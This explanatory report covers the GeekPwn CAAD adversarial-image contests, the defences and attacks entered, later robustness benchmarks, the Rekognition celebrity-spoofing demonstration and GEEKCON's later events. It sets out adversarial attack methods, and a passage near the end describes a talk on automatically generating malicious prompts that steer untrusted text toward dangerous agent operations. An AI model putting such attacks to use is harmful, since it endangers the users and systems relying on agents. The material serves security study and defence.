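Adversarial training, run on 128 processors, accounts for most of the contest result. The averaging blocks, which are the "feature denoising" in the paper's title, added at most 6.4 points. Part of that gain may come from making the network larger, since blocks that did no averaging added one point. Blocks that averaged only over small neighbourhoods did no better than the blocks without averaging.

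Xie's team had also trained its own model, which probably widened its lead over the other teams. Sharma and colleagues considered adversarial training on ImageNet impractical for most entrants, who therefore had to build on existing classifiers. Attackers could also download the public adversarially trained models and compute gradients on them directly. Other entrants presumably could not obtain Xie's model, so their attacks had to transfer to it.

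Secrecy only partly explains why the winning model held up. When Xie and colleagues attacked it with full access at ε = 16, it still labelled 56.0% of images correctly after 10 rounds and 40.4% after 100. A ResNet-152 with four averaging blocks still labelled 42.6% of images correctly after 2,000 rounds, and by then the attack had almost stopped improving. These tests were somewhat lenient because each attack aimed at one randomly chosen wrong label. An attack that accepts any wrong label is easier and would probably have lowered the figures.

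The defence substantially reduced accuracy on unaltered photographs. ResNet-152 with averaging blocks labelled 79.1% of them correctly after ordinary training but only 65.3% after adversarial training. Without the blocks, accuracy fell from 78.9% to 62.3%. The blocks therefore reduced the drop by about three points, although they made no real difference after ordinary training.

### The two-bit defence

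Sharma's team took third place with a method that needed much less computation. A computer stores each pixel value from 0 to 255 as eight binary digits, or bits. Their program kept the two highest bits of each value and discarded the rest, leaving four levels: 0–63, 64–127, 128–191 and 192–255. It then passed the simplified image to the five public adversarially trained models.

The defence can enlarge a perturbation instead of removing it. If an attacker raises a value from 100 to 132, the value moves from the second level to the third, and the defence turns a change of 32 into one of 64. This contradicts Sharma and colleagues, who wrote that the defence would remove the perturbation because the defender knew that no value could change by more than 32.

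This is common. A change of 32 in the right direction will move any value from 32 to 223 across a boundary. Only the darkest 32 values and the brightest 32 can't be moved across one. Even an attacker who doesn't know where the boundaries are, and changes each value by 32 in a random direction, will on average move half the values in the two middle levels across a boundary. The defence removes the other half of those changes, which may be why it had any effect.

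In the team's own tests, the two-bit defence labelled only 2.0% of the practice images correctly against an attack network that the team had trained. Adding mild random noise raised this to 23.8%. The attack network made classifiers answer "jigsaw puzzle", so the team then made the defence give its second choice whenever its first was "jigsaw puzzle". This raised accuracy to 42.0%, but the defence would now mislabel any real jigsaw puzzle that it recognised.

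The team acknowledged that it could make this last gain only because it knew the attack in advance. The tactic made sense in the contest, where all-or-nothing scoring meant that one attack a defence couldn't handle could ruin its score. But the gain is little evidence of security, and the patched defence scored below 10% against all 48 attackers.

### Later attacks on the champion

The winners released their models, so other researchers could attack them with full access. Wang, Li and colleagues (2020) did so at ε = 16 in *A Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Method for Probabilistic Adversarial Attack and Learning*. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is a statistical method that draws samples by simulating an object sliding without friction over an uneven surface. In this attack, the object's position is the altered image, and the model's loss determines the height of the surface. The attack adapts its step sizes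 and produces a series of adversarial examples instead of one.

After 10 steps, the new attack produced the chosen wrong label on 17.5% of images, compared with 5.0% for standard projected gradient descent. After 100 steps, the figures were 36.4% and 31.6%. The new attack was much faster but only moderately stronger, and the defence did not collapse as the 2017 defences had.

The averaging blocks also still gave a modest benefit. On ResNet-152, the new attack succeeded on 35.1% of images without the blocks and 31.5% with them. This 3.6-point difference is close to the gain Xie and colleagues reported with a different attack.

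Wang and colleagues' figure of 36.4% includes only images that received the label the attacker chose, so it is not the champion's overall error rate. Xie and colleagues counted every wrong answer and found an error rate of about 60% after 100 rounds of the standard attack.

Defences that only process the image have fared worse. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2021 contest whose organisers protected ordinary classifiers with padding and blur. The contest set no fixed limit on perturbation, but human judges marked down images that looked poor or had changed their meaning. One of the top five teams fooled the first set of models on 95% of images. The overall winner fooled that set on 87% and a stronger set on 83%. Its attack combined momentum, random resizing and smoothed gradients, as did the winning targeted attack of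 2018.

### Robust image classification in 2026

Researchers now usually test ImageNet models at ε = 4, an eighth of the CAAD limit, and give the attacker full access. The standard test is AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. Its all-or-nothing score counts an image as correct only if the model withstands all four, so it can be far lower than the average across the attacks. In *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), one face classifier scored 88.8% against one of the four attacks but 0% overall, at an ε of about 8.

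*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the best model on the public leaderboard RobustBench classifies 62.1% of images correctly under AutoAttack at ε = 4, and 78.8% of unaltered images. Across 30 models, the average under attack is 46.7%. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, November 2026) reports a similar 62.3% for the best of four strong models. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so progress on this test may have slowed, or researchers may have lost interest in it.

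These numbers are hard to compare with those from 2018:

| Model and test | ε | Attacker's access | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAAD champion, 48 contest attacks | 32 | None | 50.6 |
| CAAD champion, 100-round targeted attack | 16 | Full | 40.4 |
| Best RobustBench model, AutoAttack | 4 | Full | 62.1 |

In the contest, the champion faced much larger perturbations, but the attackers could not see the model and had about a second per image. A fair comparison would require testing the old and new models at the same ε with the same attacks. Accuracy on unaltered images has clearly improved. Bunzel gives an average of 62.6% for robust models published in 2019 and 77.4% for those from 2024, though robust models are still 8.5 points behind ordinary models of the same design on average.

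All such scores are upper limits because, as *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) points out, an undiscovered stronger attack could lower them. They also hold only for the kind of change the test allows. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites a benchmark of 16 models and nine attack types in which worst-case accuracy fell below random guessing.

Robust models also do not classify images as people do. Reznik and colleagues used pairs drawn from four robust models to generate images on which the two models gave different answers, then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each model agreed with people about half the time on the images generated with it. The average across the four had to be about 50%, because each choice matched exactly one model in the pair, but one model could have matched people much more often than the others, and none did. Another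 17 robust models, which were not used to generate the images, agreed with the participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

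## What did the live contests and the face and voice challenges show?

The online competition ran programs against each other on the organisers' machines. At GeekPwn's live events, people attacked AI products on stage, and some did so by breaking into ordinary software.

### The 2017 AI session

In June 2017 GeekPwn (2017) announced a special session on AI security for that October's contests in Silicon Valley and Shanghai, which had a total prize pool of RMB 5 million. The session took two kinds of entry. In "PWN AI", entrants had to make an AI system stop working or make a wrong decision. GeekPwn suggested unlocking a phone with any face, or making a self-driving system miss certain obstacles. In "AI PWN", entrants used AI to attack something else. GeekPwn suggested imitating a person's voice well enough to pass a voice check, working out a password from video of someone's hands, and solving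 CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep automated programs out.

Under these rules, an entrant could beat a face-recognition product without fooling its model, as a computer science graduate with the alias tyy did in Shanghai. She got past a face-recognition door lock in two and a half minutes, according to Yicai Global's *Female hacker cracks facial recognition system bicycle sharing apps in minutes* (2017). She used flaws in the system's software to change its stored face data, and could then open the door with any face. It is not clear whether she needed physical access to the lock or reached it over a network.

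The recognition model compared the face at the door with a stored one, which tyy had tampered with, so the model itself may have worked perfectly. This was a conventional hack, of the kind a manufacturer can usually fix. She also took less than a minute to break into four bicycle-sharing apps through conventional security flaws that exposed a rider's journeys and account balance.

The team NorthwestSec used deep learning to attack Google's reCAPTCHA at the Silicon Valley event, according to the description of its later GeekPwn talk. The description includes no success rate, so it's hard to judge how well the attack worked. A program with a good enough model can solve such a puzzle as a human visitor is asked to, without an adversarial example or a software flaw.

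The evidence on voice is weaker. GeekPwn's announcement invited people to beat a voice check with synthetic speech, but it doesn't show whether anyone succeeded. Conventional targets still made up much of the programme in 2017. SHINE's *Hackers show skills at contest* (2017) reports 80 experts and 40 devices and services, including payment terminals, routers and cloud storage.

### The live contest at DEF CON

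GeekPwn held its first CAAD CTF in August 2018 at DEF CON, a large annual hacking conference in Las Vegas. In a "capture the flag" contest, or CTF, teams usually attack each other's systems while defending their own. In the CAAD version, the systems were image classifiers. LG_Cat, who posted a notice on the Hak5 hacking forum, gave the venue as Caesars Palace and the date as 10 August, but the organisers later dated the Las Vegas event to 11 August in a press release.

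Six teams each brought a classifier, which first had to pass an accuracy test. In each of six rounds, every team received a different image and had to alter it so that another team's classifier would give it a label the judges had chosen. Nobody saw the images before the contest started. The organisers matched attackers with defenders at random.

These were targeted attacks on hidden models, the hardest kind in the online competition. Teams could not send test images to a rival's classifier and see its answers, according to an article on Alibaba Cloud (2018) about the winners, so they had to rely on transfer, in which images made to fool one model also fool another.

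Tsinghua University's TSAIL came first, using its momentum method against an ensemble of standard networks, including Inception-v4, ResNet and DenseNet. NorthwestSec came second and a team called YYZZ third, ahead of UCNESL, Tencent's Blade Team and JD-Omega (KEEN, 2018). Keen published no scores. If each team received one image per round, the whole ranking was based on 36 images, compared with 5,000 in the final round of the 2017 competition. TSAIL's win is consistent with its record elsewhere, but with so few images, luck could easily have decided the places below it.

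The article on TSAIL's win also describes two defences from the same laboratory. One, reverse cross-entropy, trains a classifier so that adversarial examples are easier to detect. The classifier learns to give the correct label a high probability and to spread the rest evenly over the wrong labels. With four labels, an unaltered panda might get 97% for "panda" and 1% for each of the others. Suppose an attacker alters the picture just enough to change the top label, giving 50% for "gibbon", 48% for "panda" and 1% for each of the other two. The detector measures how evenly the probability is spread over the labels below the top one. Here the split is 48, 1 and 1, which is very uneven, so the detector flags the image. To avoid detection, an attacker has to find an image that gets the wrong label and has the remaining probability spread evenly. It is unclear whether TSAIL used this defence in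 Las Vegas.

Detection was especially useful in this contest because the attacks were targeted. If a classifier flagged a possible attack, it could return any label, correct or not, except the one the judges had chosen, and the attack would fail. The accuracy test presumably stopped teams from returning random labels all the time.

### What NorthwestSec learned on stage

NorthwestSec built its defence around this idea. Its five members were independent security researchers and data engineers who had never entered such a contest, and they decided to combine public code instead of inventing their own methods. One member explained the result in the team's GeekPwn talk, shortly after the CTF.

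The defence passed each image to two classifiers, one using random padding and the other a denoiser. These were the methods behind the two best defences of 2017. If the classifiers disagreed, the program returned zero or a random label. The team also added a standard filter that smooths an image but keeps its edges sharp. In one test, an attack built to beat the denoiser succeeded 96% of the time without the filter and roughly 45% with it.

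Some attacks fooled both classifiers into giving the same wrong label, so the team added a check using k-means clustering, an older method that groups similar images without a neural network. The team sorted images into ten groups and worked out which of the 1,000 labels went with each group. If the classifiers' label did not fit the image's group, the program again returned zero or a random label.

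In a test on 1,000 images, 94% stayed in the same group after an attack altered them. This result is weaker than it sounds because there are only ten groups for 1,000 labels, or about 100 labels per group on average, so a panda misclassified as a gibbon may still seem to be in the right group. The groups could also be stable without matching the labels well.

In the team's own tests of the finished defence, six strong attacks reached their target label almost 0% of the time. The defence still lost points on stage, and the speaker thought the clustering step had the most room for improvement. The team's tests had apparently not covered everything rivals would try. The organisers of the 2017 competition had wanted to address this problem by having independent teams attack each defence.

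NorthwestSec also misjudged the attacking side. The rules limited how long a classifier could take per image, so the team put speed first when choosing its defence. The rules did not limit the type or number of attacks, so the team chose attacks for strength alone. It prepared an attack for every published defence it could find, including one that reached its target label about 98% of the time against the 2017 denoiser. But the strong attacks took so long to run that the team could try only one or two each time.

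The online competition allowed one second per image, so entrants had to consider speed. The CTF had no such limit for attacks, but a team that used a slow attack lost its chance to try another. When a team doesn't know which defence it faces, several quick attempts may be more useful than one strong one.

### The CAAD Village

DEF CON also has "villages", areas with their own talks and activities on a particular subject. GeekPwn ran a CAAD Village with ten talks at the nearby Flamingo hotel on 10 and 11 August. Each of the six CTF teams apparently gave one. According to KEEN, the other speakers came from Clemson University, the University of California, Baidu's X-Lab and Tencent's Yunding Lab.

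Two graduate students from Berkeley, Rohan Taori and Amog Kamsetty, spoke about targeted black-box attacks on speech recognition. Such an attack adds a small disturbance to a recording so that the software transcribes it as words the attacker chose. The talk is the clearest example of voice work at GeekPwn in 2018, but it is not evidence that synthetic speech could pass a voiceprint check, which identifies the speaker rather than the words.

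Jia Yunhan of Baidu demonstrated "Blind Eye Magic", which Keen described as a possible way to deceive car radar. Shi Bo of Tencent talked about using generative adversarial networks to help malware evade antivirus software, and using the results to improve detection.

In another talk, *High Frequenzy Targeted Attacks*, Yao Zhao of Microsoft and Yuzhe Zhao of Google Research argued that targeted attacks on image classifiers rarely transfer and that only attackers who know the classifier can get past existing defences. They proposed a stronger form of adversarial training against such attackers. Both had doctorates from Yale, and their initials suggest that they were team YYZZ. The online competition soon weakened their claim about transfer. With smoothed gradients, the winning team's targeted attack made the 2017 champion defence output the chosen label on about 60% of images, although the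 team had not built the attack on that defence's denoiser.

Keen's list of the speakers' institutions does not include Google Brain. Yuzhe Zhao worked at Google, but on language understanding in a different research group. The announcements made the connection seem closer than it was. Huanqiu's *全球顶尖黑客大赛GeekPwn2018喊你去拉斯维加斯* (2018), for example, said that GeekPwn had launched CAAD with Google Brain and Berkeley and would hold it in Las Vegas. Kurakin and Goodfellow of Google Brain did help launch the competition, but there is no sign that they or their colleagues took part in the village.

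The CAAD Village was also separate from DEF CON's AI Village, which had its own talks, panels and workshops that year. Both villages covered adversarial machine learning and malware.

### Schwarzenegger in Shanghai

The second CAAD CTF took place on 24 October 2018 at the Himalaya Art Center in Shanghai, again with six teams. IYSWIM ("if you see what I mean") won, followed by OWLET and TSAIL. According to GeekPwn, the winning team consisted of Yuxin Wu of Facebook and Cihang Xie of Johns Hopkins. Both also belonged to the group that won the online defence track with feature denoising. Yicai Global's *Chinese hackers crack Amazon code so that anyone can be Arnold Schwarzenegger* describes IYSWIM as a team of six, perhaps through confusion with the number of teams.

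The teams had to make AI systems label a spacecraft as a stone and missiles as safe objects. They also had to make the celebrity recognition feature of Rekognition, Amazon's commercial image-analysis service, identify the host, Jiang Changjian, as Arnold Schwarzenegger. IYSWIM completed all three tasks and beat Rekognition in 20 minutes. The other five teams made about 90 attempts without success.

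Wu told Yicai Global that he had practised with open-source code for FaceNet, a face-recognition model from Google. FaceNet turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers, so that two photographs of the same person produce similar lists. Wu gave no details of his attack in that interview, but the natural way to use such a model is to look for an altered photograph x′ that makes this distance as small as possible:

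‖F(x′) − F(t)‖²

Here F is the model that produces the list of numbers, and t is a photograph of Schwarzenegger. The attacker starts with a photograph of Jiang and uses the gradient to change its pixels, as in the other attacks, while keeping each change within some limit. If the lists for the two photographs become similar enough, FaceNet will classify them as the same person, and the attacker hopes that Amazon's model will too.

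This was quite different from the door lock attack in 2017. IYSWIM gave Amazon's service an image that the model got wrong. IYSWIM did not break into Amazon's computers or change any stored data, although Yicai Global said it "broke into" the system. The number of failed attempts suggests that teams could submit images repeatedly and see the answers, which would be more access than they had to each other's classifiers in Las Vegas.

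The demonstration is good evidence that a targeted attack could fool a commercial face-recognition model without access to its internals, but poor evidence of how often this would work, because it involved only one face and one target, and five other capable teams failed. Neither GeekPwn nor Yicai Global reported the size of the perturbation or the confidence of Amazon's match, so the headline's claim that "anyone" could be Schwarzenegger is much too strong.

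The result is also far from proof that an attacker could open a locked door. GeekPwn connected it with phones, airport checks and smart locks, and Yicai Global with unstaffed shops and a KFC restaurant where customers could pay by smiling at a camera. In these systems the attacker normally can't edit the picture between the camera and the model. They would have to change something in front of the camera, such as their glasses or make-up, and the change would have to work in different light and from different angles. NorthwestSec's speaker had said in Las Vegas that attacks outside the computer had more factors to deal with. A phone or lock may also check for depth or movement to make sure a live person is present.

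Celebrity recognition is also a different task from phone unlocking. It searches a library of famous people for a likely match, and if Jiang was not in that library, the correct result was no match. A phone only has to decide whether the face in front of it belongs to its owner. The demonstration is more relevant to services that accept uploaded photographs, because the attacker controls the pixels in those, but each service would need its own test.

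### From GeekPwn to GEEKCON

GeekPwn continued its AI contests in 2019. A preview in the Chinese outlet Huanqiu, *GeekPwn2019打响极客下一战,剑指产业互联网安全* (2019), announced AI attack and defence in Shanghai that October, along with ways to become "invisible" under surveillance. The other new contests had less to do with AI models. In one, entrants used detectors they had built to search a closed room for hidden cameras. Another, organised with Tencent's Yunding Lab, had entrants attack a simulation of a real cloud-computing system.

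The contest is now called GEEKCON. Its website describes it as the new version of GeekPwn, started by the security research company DarkNavy (GEEKCON, 2025). It had changed its name by October 2023, when it held a final in Shanghai as GeekCon, according to Sixth Tone. The change probably came after the 2022 event, since a speaker's biography at the security conference HITB lists wins at "GeekPwn, GeekCon 2022 & 2023", but this wording is ambiguous.

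DarkNavy's chairman and chief executive is Wang Qi, the founder of GeekPwn, so the contest has stayed with the same person. Sixth Tone dates DarkNavy to 2011, but the registration number on GEEKCON's website begins with 2021, which suggests but doesn't prove that the company is much newer.

GEEKCON does not explicitly explain its new name, but its stated aims suggest a greater interest in measurement. DarkNavy developed a scoring system called AVSS to assess how well a product's protections withstand real attacks, and the 2023 final used the AVSS name. Wang told Sixth Tone that security needed a more standardised approach. He complained that when a security department does its job, nothing happens, and companies then wonder what they are paying for.

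The 2023 contest focused on phones and cars. Of the 93 teams that entered, six reached the final, where masked contestants had 20 minutes to unlock a new SUV through its software and drive it away. AI returned to the programme as one of several subjects. For the May 2024 event in Singapore, the organisers planned to re-create attacks on AI and on blockchain-based services, according to *Unveiling cyber secrets to fortify digital systems at GeekCon 2024* (Chng, 2024).

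GEEKCON held events in Dubai and Shanghai in 2025, and the AI content mostly covered software flaws in products that contain AI. Fengyu Liu of Fudan University gave a talk on agents, programs in which a language model can use tools and take actions. He looked for places where text from an untrusted source could reach a dangerous operation, such as a command that the agent runs. His method automatically generated malicious prompts and steered them towards those weak points. As with an adversarial example, the attacker controls only the input, but here the weakness lies partly in the code around the model, which a developer can correct.

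Shipei Qu and Zikai Xu of DarkNavy won a special award for taking remote control of robots through several previously unknown flaws. Gewu Lab won another for hijacking drones or making them crash. GEEKCON's list of 2025 awards and contests includes no successor to CAAD.
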